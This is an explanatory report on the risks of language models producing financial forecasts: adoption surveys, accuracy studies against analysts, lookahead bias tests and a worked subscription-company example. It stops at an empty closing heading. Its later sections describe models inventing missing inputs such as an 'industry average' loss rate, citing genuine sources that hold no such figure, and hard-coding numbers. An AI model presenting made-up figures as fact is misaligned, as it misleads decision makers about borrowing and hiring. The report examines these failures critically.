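# Risks of language models producing financial forecasts for corporate decision makers

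## How companies forecast and where language models enter

Financial forecasting means estimating what a company will earn, spend and hold in cash over a future period. In most companies of any size, a financial planning and analysis (FP&A) team prepares these forecasts for management, along with budgets and scenarios. Over the past few years, many of these teams have started using language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from large amounts of text and produces its output, including numbers, by predicting what comes next. An analyst might ask one to forecast next year's revenue directly, build the spreadsheet, or write the paragraph that explains the result to the board.

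A finished forecast does not show where its numbers came from. A figure of $126.0m on a board slide looks the same whether it came from billing records and a sales manager's judgment or from a growth rate that a language model generated because nobody had supplied one. Executives use that figure to decide on hiring and borrowing, and an auditor may later ask for its source. The seriousness of the risk depends a good deal on where in the process the model is used.

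### What the finance team produces

The budget is the annual plan of revenue and spending, which management proposes and the board approves, usually before the year begins. The average budget takes 8.7 weeks to produce, the same as three years earlier despite heavy spending on planning software, according to the Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Reveals Structured Scenario Planning Separates Top-Performing Corporate Finance Teams* (2026), which draws on responses from 332 finance practitioners.

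Some of the budget's assumptions are therefore out of date by the time the year starts, and the team issues forecasts to update the budget. A current-year forecast runs to the end of the financial year, so it covers less time as the year goes on. A rolling forecast always covers the same length of time, such as the next twelve months, because the team adds a new month or quarter as each one ends. Only 43% of the organizations in the association's survey use rolling forecasts.

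The team also prepares scenarios. The association separates scenario planning, which projects outcomes for several sets of circumstances, from sensitivity analysis, which changes one variable and holds the rest constant. A recession scenario might lower new sales, raise customer losses and delay payments at once, while a sensitivity analysis would change only one of these. The team then condenses this work into board papers with a few figures, a chart or two and some explanation, and directors rarely see the underlying analysis.

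Companies most often build their forecasts in spreadsheets. *Closing the AI Readiness Gap in 2026* (Rudakova, 2026) summarizes an FP&A Trends Group survey of 475 finance professionals in which spreadsheets were still the dominant planning tool. Good practice is to build the spreadsheet on drivers, the input assumptions, such as price or customer loss rate, used to calculate the forecast. In the same survey, 40% of respondents had only basic driver models or none. Without drivers, a forecast tends to be last year's figure plus, for example, 5%, and nobody can say which part of the business the growth is supposed to come from.

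The decisions that rest on all this are large ones. Department heads get permission to hire if the revenue forecast can carry the salaries. A new product or warehouse goes ahead if the forecast shows the cash for it. Lenders ask for projections before they lend, and loan agreements often cap a company's debt at some multiple of its profit. A listed company may also give public guidance, telling investors what revenue or profit to expect, and its share price can fall sharply if it misses. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready CFO Report* (2026), 42% of senior finance leaders were responsible for capital allocation and investment decisions and 32% for investor relations, so the person who receives the forecast is often the one who spends money on the strength of it. (Wolters Kluwer, which sells planning software, surveyed 1,672 of them.)

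Finance teams have little confidence in their longer-range forecasts, even when people make them. *The Readiness Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports from the FP&A Trends survey that 44% of organizations can plan with high confidence only up to three months ahead, and 29% can do so beyond six. Chatterjee works for OneStream, a planning-software vendor that sponsored the survey and benefits if finance teams feel underequipped. Still, an annual budget extends beyond the period most teams can plan with high confidence, so language models are being added to a process that already involves a good deal of guesswork.

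### A subscription company's forecast

Imagine a company that sells software by subscription. It has 10,000 customers, each paying $12,000 a year. It loses 10% of its customers a year and expects to win 1,500 new ones next year. To keep the sums simple, every contract starts and renews on January 1, so a customer counts for the whole year or not at all. The forecast is then:

- Customers: 10,000 − 1,000 + 1,500 = 10,500
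- Revenue: 10,500 × $12,000 = $126.0m
- Operating profit, which is revenue less running costs: $126.0m − $114.0m = $12.0m

| Number | Kind | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 customers | Record | Billing system |
| $12,000 a year | Record for this year, assumption for next | Contracts, then a pricing decision |
| 10% loss rate | Record for this year, assumption for next | Billing system, then someone's judgment |
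| 1,500 new customers | Assumption | Sales team's estimate |
| $114.0m of costs | Assumption | Department budgets |
| 10,500 customers | Arithmetic | Calculated from the rows above |
| $126.0m of revenue | Arithmetic | Calculated from the rows above |
| $12.0m of operating profit | Arithmetic | Calculated from the rows above |

The rows for price and loss rate need particular attention. Their past values are facts that anyone can look up, but when the team uses the same values for next year, they become assumptions that are easy to keep treating as facts.

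A small change in one assumption can have a large effect on profit and borrowing. Each extra point on the loss rate removes 100 customers and $1.2m of revenue, which is a tenth of operating profit if costs don't change. At a 12% loss rate the company has 10,300 customers, $123.6m of revenue and $9.6m of operating profit, so revenue is less than 2% lower but profit is 20% lower. If the company's lender caps debt at three times operating profit, the borrowing limit falls from $36.0m to $28.8m. A two-point error in the loss rate, which few people would notice in the revenue line, could therefore decide whether the company can finance an acquisition.

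### Four ways a language model takes part

An executive can ask a chat model for a forecast by typing a question and whatever figures they think to include. Suppose they enter the company's 10,000 customers, $12,000 annual price and 1,500 expected new customers, and ask for next year's revenue, but forget to mention the rate at which the company loses customers. The model may ask for the rate, or it may assume one that is common in text about software companies, say 8%, and answer $128.4m. The arithmetic is right, but the 8% did not come from the company. Many chat products now run a small program in the background to do the calculation, which makes the arithmetic reliable but does not check the 8%. Any number in the answer that the user did not supply may have come from the model.

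Companies also use chatbots for more routine budget work. Burt Chao, chief financial officer of the software company Nintex, told CFO Dive (2026) that when a dozen or more requests or initiatives come in, AI can take "a first cut" at combining and standardizing them. The people making the requests supply the initial figures, but a request for "two engineers from the spring" needs a salary and an exact start date before it can be compared with the others. If the request doesn't include them, the model may fill them in.

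**Writing spreadsheet formulas or code.** Here the user describes the sheet and the calculation, the model returns a formula or a short program, and the spreadsheet does the computing. Anyone can rerun the result and get the same answer. The model's contribution is the structure of the calculation, plus any constants it types into the formula. Structure matters more than it might seem. Consider three formulas for the subscription company:

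- Losses apply to existing customers only: 10,500 customers, $126.0m.
- Losses apply to existing and new customers together: 11,500 × 90% = 10,350 customers, $124.2m.
- Revenue follows the average of opening and closing customers, a common choice where contracts start throughout the year: 10,250 customers, $123.0m.

All three run without an error message. The first is right only because of the company's January 1 convention, which the model could not have taken into account if the user never mentioned it. The first and last differ by $3.0m, a quarter of the operating profit. The forecast can also go wrong later. If the model writes 0.10 into the formula instead of a reference to the cell holding the loss rate, the forecast will not change when someone updates that cell to 12%.

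**Calling a statistical forecasting program.** The model receives a history, for instance several years of customer counts, passes it to an established forecasting method and then explains the output. One such method, exponential smoothing, blends the latest observation with the previous estimate:

new estimate = *w* × latest observation + (1 − *w*) × previous estimate

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. If the running estimate of the loss rate stood at 12% and the latest year came in at 10%, a weight of 0.5 gives 11% and revenue of $124.8m, and a weight of 0.8 gives 10.4% and $125.5m. The forecast number comes from the program, which returns the same answer every time for the same data and settings. Many such programs also return a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the actual outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%.

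Forecasting software usually fits the weight to the history, but if the language model sets the weight, it has put a number into the forecast. The model also chooses how many years of history to pass to the software, which can change the result as much as the weight does. Its explanation is less constrained by the calculation, because the software returned only the figure of 11%. If the model writes that losses should settle because the new onboarding process has cut early cancellations by two points, the user needs to check whether the process or the two-point drop appears in the company's data.

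**Working as an agent inside planning software.** An agent is a language model that carries out several steps by itself with tools such as spreadsheets, databases or code. It receives an instruction ("update the forecast and draft the board pages") and permission to access the company's systems. It might then query the billing database, fill in the drivers, run the calculation, produce two scenarios, write the commentary and return the finished package.

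An agent can add numbers in all the ways above, and it can also make the figures taken from company records unreliable. The model writes the query that produces the figure of 10,000 customers, which an analyst would otherwise have copied from a report. If that query leaves out 300 customers whose invoices are overdue, the forecast starts from 9,700 customers and comes to $122.8m, even though every later calculation is correct. The user sees the forecast and would have to look for the query to find the error.

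Some finance chiefs want AI to do much of this work. *In 2026 CFOs predict AI transformation, not just efficiency gains* (Estrada, 2025) collected predictions from more than a dozen of them. Marie Myers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise expected the company's agents to automate forecasting and the quarterly close of the accounts during 2026. Joy Mbanugo of the software company CXApp described running hundreds or thousands of acquisition scenarios before a board's first discussion. These were hopes, and many came from executives whose companies sell AI products. Each scenario also needs its own set of drivers, and no finance team will read a thousand sets, so whoever writes the rule that generates them in effect decides the forecast.

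The working examples so far are more modest. Rudakova describes agents doing two finance tasks other than forecasting at a large private American company. The agents cut the time to produce an ad hoc report from ten minutes to one and the time to search finance documents from eight minutes to thirty seconds.

### The older machine-learning forecasts

Companies used other kinds of AI for forecasting well before language models arrived. EY's *How AI is transforming FP&A* (2025) notes that machine learning has long supported forecasting and anomaly detection, and that generative AI (systems that create text, images or code) adds a way to question data, simulate scenarios and produce commentary in plain language.

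To forecast customer losses with machine learning, the subscription company's analysts would record details about each past customer, such as how often its staff logged in, how many complaints it made and whether it paid on time, as well as whether it left. A program would learn which patterns came before a departure and give every current customer a probability of leaving. The sum of the 10,000 probabilities is the expected number of losses. If they average 0.10, that is 1,000 customers.

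A program trained on a company's past data to make one kind of forecast produces nothing without that data, and analysts can test it by hiding the latest year and comparing its predictions with what happened. A language model will answer even without company data, and its answer can change with the wording of the question. However, a program that has learned from years of 10% customer losses will keep predicting about 10% after a competitor halves its prices, unless price was among the things it learned from. A user can tell a language model about the price cut, though the model may not adjust the loss rate by a sensible amount.

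### How many companies do this

Surveys in 2026 report very high use of AI in forecasting. Most do not count language models separately, and nearly all come from firms that sell software or advice to finance departments.

The most widely circulated figure comes from *Synchronize* (2026), the consulting firm Protiviti's second-quarter survey of 902 finance leaders worldwide. It reports that use of AI for financial forecasting rose from 58% to 76% in a year. These percentages cover only finance organizations that already use AI, which were 72% of the total in 2025 and 77% in 2026, so the rise among all finance organizations was from about 42% to about 59%. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Forecasting Jumps Among CFOs, But ROI Remains Elusive* (2026) lists the two percentages in its table of findings without noting that they cover only AI users, and readers could easily mistake them for shares of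 all companies.

The jump in forecasting may also be overstated. In the same survey, use of AI fell from 33% to 15% for pricing strategy and from 33% to 12% for portfolio optimization. Companies do not usually drop tools that fast. A change in who responded, or in what they counted as AI, seems at least as likely an explanation, and either could also have inflated the forecasting figure. Protiviti says that a smaller fall, in process automation, may be an anomaly.

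The question was how the finance organization was employing AI, "including generative AI and/or agentic AI", so the figure could include a company whose only AI is a machine-learning sales forecast from 2019.

Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing Risk* (2026) reports a lower figure for larger companies. The accounting and consulting firm polled 200 North American finance chiefs at companies with at least $1bn in revenue between May 22 and June 7, 2026. It found that 44% use AI for financial planning and budgeting, and 51% use it for tasks like meeting transcripts and email drafts. Deloitte compares its finding that 93% of companies now use AI in key operations with a 2024 survey in which 66% were still experimenting with generative AI or only reading and talking about it. The earlier question was about generative AI and the later one about AI in general, so some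 of the apparent progress may come from the change in the question.

KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026) also reports a figure of 76%, which is the share of all 1,013 respondents whose organizations use AI in financial planning. KPMG defines AI as the simulation of human intelligence in machines, which covers almost any predictive software, and 58% of its sample came from technology and financial services. Wolters Kluwer's 62% for budgeting, forecasting and performance analysis is the share of finance leaders who expect AI and advanced analytics to bring major change there within three years. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), from the Atlanta Fed, which has nothing to sell, found that 80% of firms will invest in AI during 2026, but it did not include a question about forecasting.

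The FP&A Trends survey is the most useful here because it separates the technologies and covers planning teams specifically. Chatterjee reports that 21% of those teams use generative AI, another 25% plan to, and 12% use machine learning in forecasting. At most a third therefore use either technology, well below 59% or 76%. Some of the difference may come from the samples, since KPMG included only companies with at least $250m in revenue. The gap is wider for agents. In KPMG's sample, 537 of the 1,013 were scaling up agents somewhere in the finance function or had gone further, while only 15% of the FP&A Trends respondents expected to be using them within six months.

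Judging from this evidence, probably about a fifth of planning teams used a language model for some part of their work in mid-2026, with a higher share among the largest companies. The share that let it produce the forecast figures must be smaller, and even fewer would show directors those figures unchecked. Bramwell (2026), in *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time*, reports a survey by the software vendor Datarails in which the vast majority of finance chiefs did not trust AI to produce board-ready material.

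## How accurate the forecasts are, and why past tests overstate it

In recent studies, language models usually forecast listed companies' results less accurately than professional analysts do, although they can pick out useful signals from company documents. Many of the tests cover past years, and the model's training text may already contain the results. This can make the model look more accurate than it is, a problem researchers call lookahead bias.

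### Against professional analysts

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase, 2026) is the most direct comparison. It tested four AI research agents, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity, against the analysts of a financial research firm. The test covered 25 large US companies, picked at random from technology, finance and health care, and used reports that the analysts had published before the results for the first two quarters of fiscal 2025. The agents searched the web and wrote reports on the same companies and quarters, following the same outline.

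The researchers measured error as the size of the miss divided by the average of the forecast and the actual figure. If the subscription company forecasts revenue of $126.0m and earns $123.6m, the miss is $2.4m, the average is $124.8m and the error is 1.9%. The average errors, in percent, were:

| Measure | Analysts | Best agent | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6 | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization | 6.6 | 10.8 | 38.6 |
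| Operating income | 5.3 | 16.8 | 29.9 |
| Net income | 7.4 | 14.3 | 21.6 |
| Earnings per share | 27.6 | 27.2 | 39.1 |
| Free cash flow | 51.9 | 9.5 | 18.5 |

The analysts were much more accurate on the first four measures. On operating income, the best agent's error was about three times theirs. Suppose the subscription company's forecast of $12.0m in operating profit turns out too high. With an error of 5.3%, it earns about $11.4m, and with an error of 16.8%, about $10.1m. With debt capped at three times profit, the company could borrow about $34m in the first case and $30m in the second.

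The best agents matched the analysts on earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. They forecast free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, far more accurately than the analysts did. This gap may come more from definitions than from skill, because analysts calculate free cash flow in several ways, and a forecast of one version will score badly when measured against another.

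Some of the agents' scores may also overstate their accuracy. The most accurate agent overall used Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, after most large US companies had reported their first-quarter results. That agent probably wrote some of its reports when those results were already online.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker models on a much larger sample, which in full holds 45,964 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024. For each report, 13 freely downloadable models predicted the US company's next-quarter earnings per share from the section in which managers discuss the business, a ranking of the company's accounts against other companies', and a summary of analysts' forecasts. The strongest models came closer to actual earnings than the median analyst about 40–43% of the time, and closer than the best analyst 22–25% of the time.

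In a second version, the models received the analysts' average forecast and could only adjust it up or down. More of their forecasts then fell within the range of the analysts' own (59.5%, up from 41.1%), but the average error against actual earnings went up. An executive who checks a generated forecast by comparing it with other people's expectations could easily miss the larger error.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues also asked the models to rank companies by how the stock market would react to their reports, and Qwen3-32B did better than ridge regression, a simple statistical method. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, Qwen3-32B scored 0.101. Ridge regression scored 0.071 using company accounts and analysts' expectations, and 0.074 when it also used the text. These are all weak correlations, although investors can profit from weak ones. The comparison was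 not quite even, because the researchers fitted the regression only to earlier years, while Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its training text may cover the whole test period.

### Forecasting events that have not happened

The safest way to rule out recall is to ask models questions whose answers are not yet known. *FinDeepForecast* (Li, Yao et al., 2026) did this for ten weeks from October 27, 2025. It issued new questions every Thursday, and the models had until Sunday to answer. Of the 1,394 questions, 723 were about scheduled company figures such as earnings per share, from a pool of 1,314 listed companies. The rest covered economic statistics and yes/no events, such as a merger or a change of chief executive.

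A numerical answer counted as right if it fell within a set percentage of the actual figure. The best of the 13 AI systems scored 39.5 out of 100. The systems did well on the yes/no questions but much worse on the numerical ones, the kind that matter for a budget. Most also did better in the US and China than in markets with less published information. No analysts took the test, so it is hard to say how well people would have done. The models were among the leading ones of late 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

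The most encouraging live result comes from *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a study of share prices by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index by how likely they were to beat the market. They then calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring stocks and betting against the five lowest.

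When the chatbot was asked a simple question, the average return was 0.35% a month above the index, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Detailed instructions with six weighted factors to consider raised this excess return to 2.24% a month. It reached 3.04% when a person also reviewed the answers and had the chatbot correct its mistakes.

These returns are impressive, but ten months is a short record. The chatbots' accuracy on individual stocks also hardly changed between methods. They correctly predicted whether a stock would beat the index 55.4% of the time with the simple question, 57.9% with detailed instructions and 57.1% with human review, compared with about 50% for guessing. Human review raised the return without raising the share of correct predictions, which makes luck a more plausible explanation. The review could also continue after the month had begun, when the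 reviewer might have seen how prices were moving, although the chatbots were supposed to use only earlier information. These results support the recommendation in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, to judge forecast quality separately from investment returns.

The chatbots made mistakes in their working that would matter just as much in a budget. They combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, used another company's accounts because the names were similar, and calculated averages of two numbers that did not lie between them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found fewer of these errors in later versions, but some persisted in January 2026.

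### How lookahead bias works

Live tests are slow, so most researchers use past events. Suppose someone wants to know how well a model would have forecast a company's 2022 revenue:

1. A developer trains the model on text published up to the end of 2023. That text includes the company's 2022 results and the news articles about them.
2. The tester gives the model the company's accounts for 2021 and asks it to forecast 2022.
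3. The model produces its answer from the accounts and from whatever it retained of the 2022 results.
4. The answer is close to the actual figure, and the tester concludes that the model forecasts well.

The tester can't see how much of the answer came from recall. The model's explanation won't help much, since the model can describe sensible reasoning whether or not that reasoning produced the number.

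On July 28, 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765m government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If this model were shown the loan announcement and correctly predicted that the shares would rise, that would be little evidence that it can forecast, because it may be drawing on data from after the announcement.

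### A test for lookahead bias

Gao and colleagues turned this into a general test. For each company and date, they ask the model whether the outcome went up or down, and tell it to answer "unknown" if it does not recall. They give it no news or accounts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they can read off the probability of each answer. They call their measure lookahead propensity (LAP):

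LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". Since the question contains no other information, a high LAP must come from training.

Remembering an outcome is only a problem if the memory affects the forecast. Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast as:

forecast = reasoned forecast + γ × L × surprise

Here *L* is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, from 0 to 1, and LAP is the estimate of it. The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. The term γ is how much of the memorized material gets into the forecast, also from 0 to 1.

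Suppose the subscription company is listed and newspapers covered its results. A reasoned forecast puts its revenue at $126.0m, but more customers leave than expected and actual revenue is $123.6m, so the surprise is −$2.4m. If γ × *L* is 0.5, the model's "forecast" is $124.8m, and its error is half that of the reasoned forecast. If γ × *L* is 1, the "forecast" is exactly right.

Nobody can observe γ directly, so the researchers look for its effect with a regression:

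outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (LAP × forecast) + error

If β₃ is positive, the forecasts are more closely related to the outcomes in the cases the model has memorized best, which is the sign of lookahead bias. The test can show that γ is above zero but does not measure its size.

The first test used 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. Llama-3.3-70B rated each headline good, neutral or bad for the share price. Each step up in the rating went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher where LAP was 1, so the ratings looked more than twice as informative when the model already had the answer. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP, a typical amount of variation, strengthened the link between ratings and returns by about 32% of its average size.

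The second application is closer to corporate planning. The model read the first 1,000 words of each of 106,994 transcripts of calls between companies and investors, from 2006 to 2020, and predicted whether capital spending would rise or fall. The same increase in LAP strengthened the link between prediction and outcome by about 12%. The evidence of bias is weaker here, and β₃ is only just statistically significant. The model rarely recalled a company's capital spending, with LAP below 0.2 in 96.3% of cases. It mostly recalled heavily reported cases, such as Amazon's expansion in 2020.

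Llama-3.3-70B's training data end in December 2023, and LAP fell almost to zero for 2024, which is strong evidence that LAP measures memory. The researchers also point out that β₃ was no longer significant for 2024, but this adds little, because LAP hardly varied that year and the regression could hardly have detected an effect.

The model's forecasts still had some value after the cutoff. Its headline ratings predicted returns in 2024 at least as well as before. When the model predicted a significant increase in capital spending rather than no change, spending was higher by 0.55 percentage points of assets in the earlier period and 0.23 points in the later one. The later sample covers only three quarters and required different statistical controls, so lookahead bias may not explain the whole drop.

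### Memory does not always reach the forecast

A newer study, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), separates memory from forecasting more cleanly. The researchers measured when each model's financial knowledge runs out by asking it 200 multiple-choice questions about each month. They then asked four recent models to recall the earnings per share of 50 large US companies without any documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, came within five cents or 10% of the right figure for 87% of quarters before its knowledge ran out and 31% of quarters afterwards.

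Next, the models forecast the same earnings using only information from before each quarter began. GPT-5.6 Sol's average error roughly doubled between the earlier and later quarters, from 0.14% to 0.30% of the share price. The error of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model that the researchers used as a control, grew by slightly more, so the increase reflected harder quarters rather than lookahead bias. GPT-5.6 Sol gained no measurable advantage from having memorized the earlier answers. In the formula above, *L* was high and γ was close to zero.

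The models' rankings of US stocks did show signs of leakage. The four models' average accuracy, measured against the older model's, fell by 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the test moved to dates after their knowledge cutoffs. Accuracy did not fall significantly for Chinese stocks. Whether memory affects a forecast therefore seems to depend on the task. This may be because the earnings task gave the models four quarters of accounts and management's guidance, while the ranking task gave them little more than past price movements.

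The earnings test also suggests that a stronger model may not help much. In the later quarters, all four models had errors between 0.30% and 0.32% of the share price, even though one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, is small enough for a company to run itself. This comparison is rough because the periods differed a little between models.

### How far the remedies work

Telling the model to ignore information from after the forecast date is the easiest remedy and the least reliable. Gao and colleagues report that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found models still reproduced past economic figures when told to respect a cutoff date.

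Wang and colleagues replaced names, stock symbols, dates and years with placeholders and ran Qwen3-32B again. Its score for predicting the market's immediate reaction fell only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072, but its score for the following day fell from 0.039 to 0.028. They conclude that the model was not relying on explicit identifiers. However, the rest of the text was unchanged, and a distinctive product or an exact revenue figure can also identify a company.

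**Testing after the training cutoff** removes the bias, provided the tester knows the cutoff. Developers' stated dates are not always reliable. OpenAI gives February 16, 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but *FinCutBench* found that the model's financial knowledge did not reach its low point until June. Knowledge also tapers off across several months of events, so a test that starts on the official date may include events the model partly remembers. Starting the test later leaves fewer events to use, and by then the developer may have released a replacement.

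A model trained only on text from 2019 or earlier can't recall what happened in 2020. Gao and colleagues cite a model of this kind with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Wang and colleagues' smallest models had 7 billion. Training such models is expensive, and their results don't show how accurate a much larger commercial model would be.

An agent can also find the answer online. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test of 287 past questions in which agents search an archive and the live web, both restricted to material published before the forecast date. Date filters can still let later information through. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a search for documents from before 2020 returned results shaped by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.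 Search engines rank pages using later clicks and links, and website owners edit old pages without changing the date. Restricting the search also doesn't remove later information that the model learned in training.

Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 26.8% mentioned lookahead bias, and only 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or left the stock market. Forecasts are often least accurate for those companies, so leaving them out also makes a model look better. They are also the most relevant cases for a software company worried about losing customers.

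### Predicting what finance chiefs will say

Researchers can also avoid leakage by predicting something that nobody has published. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) used confidential individual answers from a long-running survey. Every quarter, Duke University, now together with two Federal Reserve banks, asks finance chiefs how optimistic they are about the US economy, from 0 to 100. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to play the finance chief of a particular company on the date of the survey, and gave it a profile of the company, web search and up to 12 of the same person's earlier answers. They then compared its answers with 6,075 real ones that finance chiefs of public companies gave between 2002 and 2025.

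The study measures how well the model predicts what finance chiefs will say, not whether they are right. If they are too optimistic, a model that imitates them perfectly will be too. A company that bought a simulated panel of finance chiefs would learn something about business sentiment, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as a forecast of demand.

The model's answers explained 27% of the variation in the real ones. How well it did depended mostly on the person's earlier answers:

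- With no earlier answers, it explained 10% of the variation.
- With one to three, it explained 33%.
- With more than three, it explained 49%.

The researchers repeated the exercise on a smaller sample with parts of the prompt removed. The company profile and web search together explained about 10%, the person's earlier answers alone explained 31%, and everything together explained 38%. The model did more than repeat the person's answer from the previous quarter, because its predictions were still informative after the researchers controlled for that answer.

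It did about as well at predicting how optimistic finance chiefs were about their own companies, explaining 24% of the variation. It explained only about 7% of the variation in how much they expected their own revenue to grow, which is the closest of the three questions to a budget, based on 3,045 answers. Among people who had answered in two consecutive quarters, the link between its predictions and their answers was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the earlier answer.

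The model's answers were also too similar to each other. Graham and colleagues divided the spread of its answers in each quarter by the spread of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means both varied equally. The average ratio was 0.90 for people whose earlier answers were in the prompt and 0.26 for people answering for the first time. At a ratio of 0.26, if the real answers had a standard deviation of 16 points, the model's would have one of about 4. Someone who simulated 50 finance chiefs without their earlier answers might mistake this similarity for agreement, when the model had too little information to tell them apart.

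The main result does not depend on one company's model. Google's Gemma 4, which the researchers ran without web search, explained 26% of the variation. Leakage seems limited, because the answers are confidential and the model's forecasts did not suddenly become pessimistic for the survey of early 2020, just before the pandemic, although that is only one quarter. The researchers say they can't rule out indirect leakage, since the model may have learned from later text how the economy turned out. They also note that finance chiefs know about pending orders and internal cost pressures that are not public.

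### What this means for a company's own forecast

Lookahead bias inflates a model's accuracy in tests on past data, but it can't improve a forecast of next year, because next year's results don't exist yet. A company may therefore trust a tool because of a test that was too easy.

Memorized results are most likely to inflate a model's apparent accuracy in vendors' demonstrations. Vendors usually show their products "forecasting" the past results of well-known listed companies, because the figures are public and the audience recognizes the names. A model is also most likely to have memorized these results. The *FinCutBench* findings suggest that memorization does not always improve the forecast, but a buyer watching a demonstration cannot tell whether it did. The buyer can ask the vendor to repeat the exercise on quarters from several months after the model's stated training cutoff, with web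 search turned off or limited to earlier material.

The subscription company's customer numbers and loss rates have never been public, so a model can't have learned them in training. If the company hides last year's figures and has the model predict them, the test is mostly free of leakage. The model may still know about general events that affected the results. For example, a model given the company's data up to 2019 may lower its forecast of new customers for 2020 because its training text describes the pandemic. The effect should be smaller for most other years.

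A private company also has none of the analysts' forecasts, public guidance or years of news coverage that exist for the listed companies in these studies, and even with that help the models usually lost to analysts. It does have detailed billing and sales records, but the studies of listed companies do not show how well a model would forecast from those. The closest evidence is the survey of finance chiefs, where the person's own history helped far more than general information about the company. This suggests that the subscription company would gain more from giving the model several years of its own loss rates than from asking it to research the software industry.

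## Fabricated and unsourced figures

A language model given a company's own records can still misread a loss rate in them, and if the rate is missing it may supply one of its own. A fabricated figure is a number that the model presents as fact although it has no basis in the inputs or in any real source. An unsourced figure is one that a reader cannot trace to a source or calculation, though it may well be right. In *MBABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, some agents typed results into cells as plain numbers instead of building formulas. The numbers were usually correct, but a reviewer who had only the spreadsheet could not have known that.

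Researchers call most of these errors hallucinations. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish output that contradicts a source document from output that adds something the document does not contain, and they note that the additions are sometimes true. Errors in forecasts need finer categories because they have different causes and remedies.

### Five ways a wrong figure gets in

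Each of these could happen to the subscription company, whose correct forecast is $126.0m:

1. The model invents an input to fill a gap. The workbook has no figure for next year's price increase, so the model assumes 3% and reports revenue of $129.8m.
2. The model misreads a real number. A table gives loss rates of 12% for last year and 10% for this year, the model takes the wrong column, and revenue comes out at $123.6m. It can also take the wrong line, or miss a note that the table is in thousands.
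3. The model makes an arithmetic slip. It has the right customer count and the right price, and multiplies them to get $120.6m.
4. The model invents an industry benchmark. It writes that comparable software companies lose 6% of their customers a year, with no study to base this on.
5. The model cites a genuine source that does not contain the number. The survey exists, and its title and publisher are correct, but it has no figure for customer losses.

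Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A reviewer who reads the list of assumptions will probably question a price increase that nobody decided on. Somebody will notice if "thousands" is read as dollars, because $114.0m of costs becomes $114,000. Using last year's loss rate of 12% is harder to spot, because it changes revenue by only 2% and the 12% does appear in the file. The invented benchmark seems the most likely to get past a reviewer, because it appears to explain where the number came from. A citation to a real survey makes that explanation more convincing, and the reviewer has to open the survey to find out that it's wrong.

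Some test designers also treat made-up figures as worse than imprecise ones. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI systems on long financial tasks, gives an answer with minor rounding differences 40 of the 50 points for numerical accuracy. A fabricated number with no traceable origin earns none of the 50 points for sourcing.

### A 6% loss rate at a company that loses 10%

Suppose an analyst asks for a three-year plan and, like the executive in the earlier example, leaves out the loss rate. This time the model writes that it has used "the industry average of 6%". The first year then has 10,900 customers and revenue of $130.8m. With 1,500 new customers every year and no price change, the plan develops like this:

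| Revenue | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the company's 10% loss rate | $126.0m | $131.4m | $136.3m |
| At the invented 6% loss rate | $130.8m | $141.0m | $150.5m |
| Gap | $4.8m | $9.6m | $14.2m |

The gap grows in the second year because the model still counts most of the 400 customers it wrongly kept in the first and wrongly keeps several hundred more. Checking whether the total looks reasonable won't help much, because the two forecasts imply growth of 5% and 9% on this year's revenue of $120.0m, and neither would look strange for a software company.

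The earlier calculations held costs at $114.0m, but serving extra customers costs money. If the company has a contribution margin of 80%, it keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after those costs. The $4.8m of imaginary revenue would then add $3.8m to forecast operating profit, raising it from $12.0m to $15.8m. With its debt capped at three times profit, the company would think it could borrow $47.5m instead of $36.0m. If it borrowed the full amount and earned $12.0m, its debt would be almost four times profit, which would breach the cap.

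The 6% could be close to a real figure for companies that sell to large corporations, or for the share of revenue lost rather than the share of customers lost, but neither would make it the right number for this company.

### Why models guess when the data are missing

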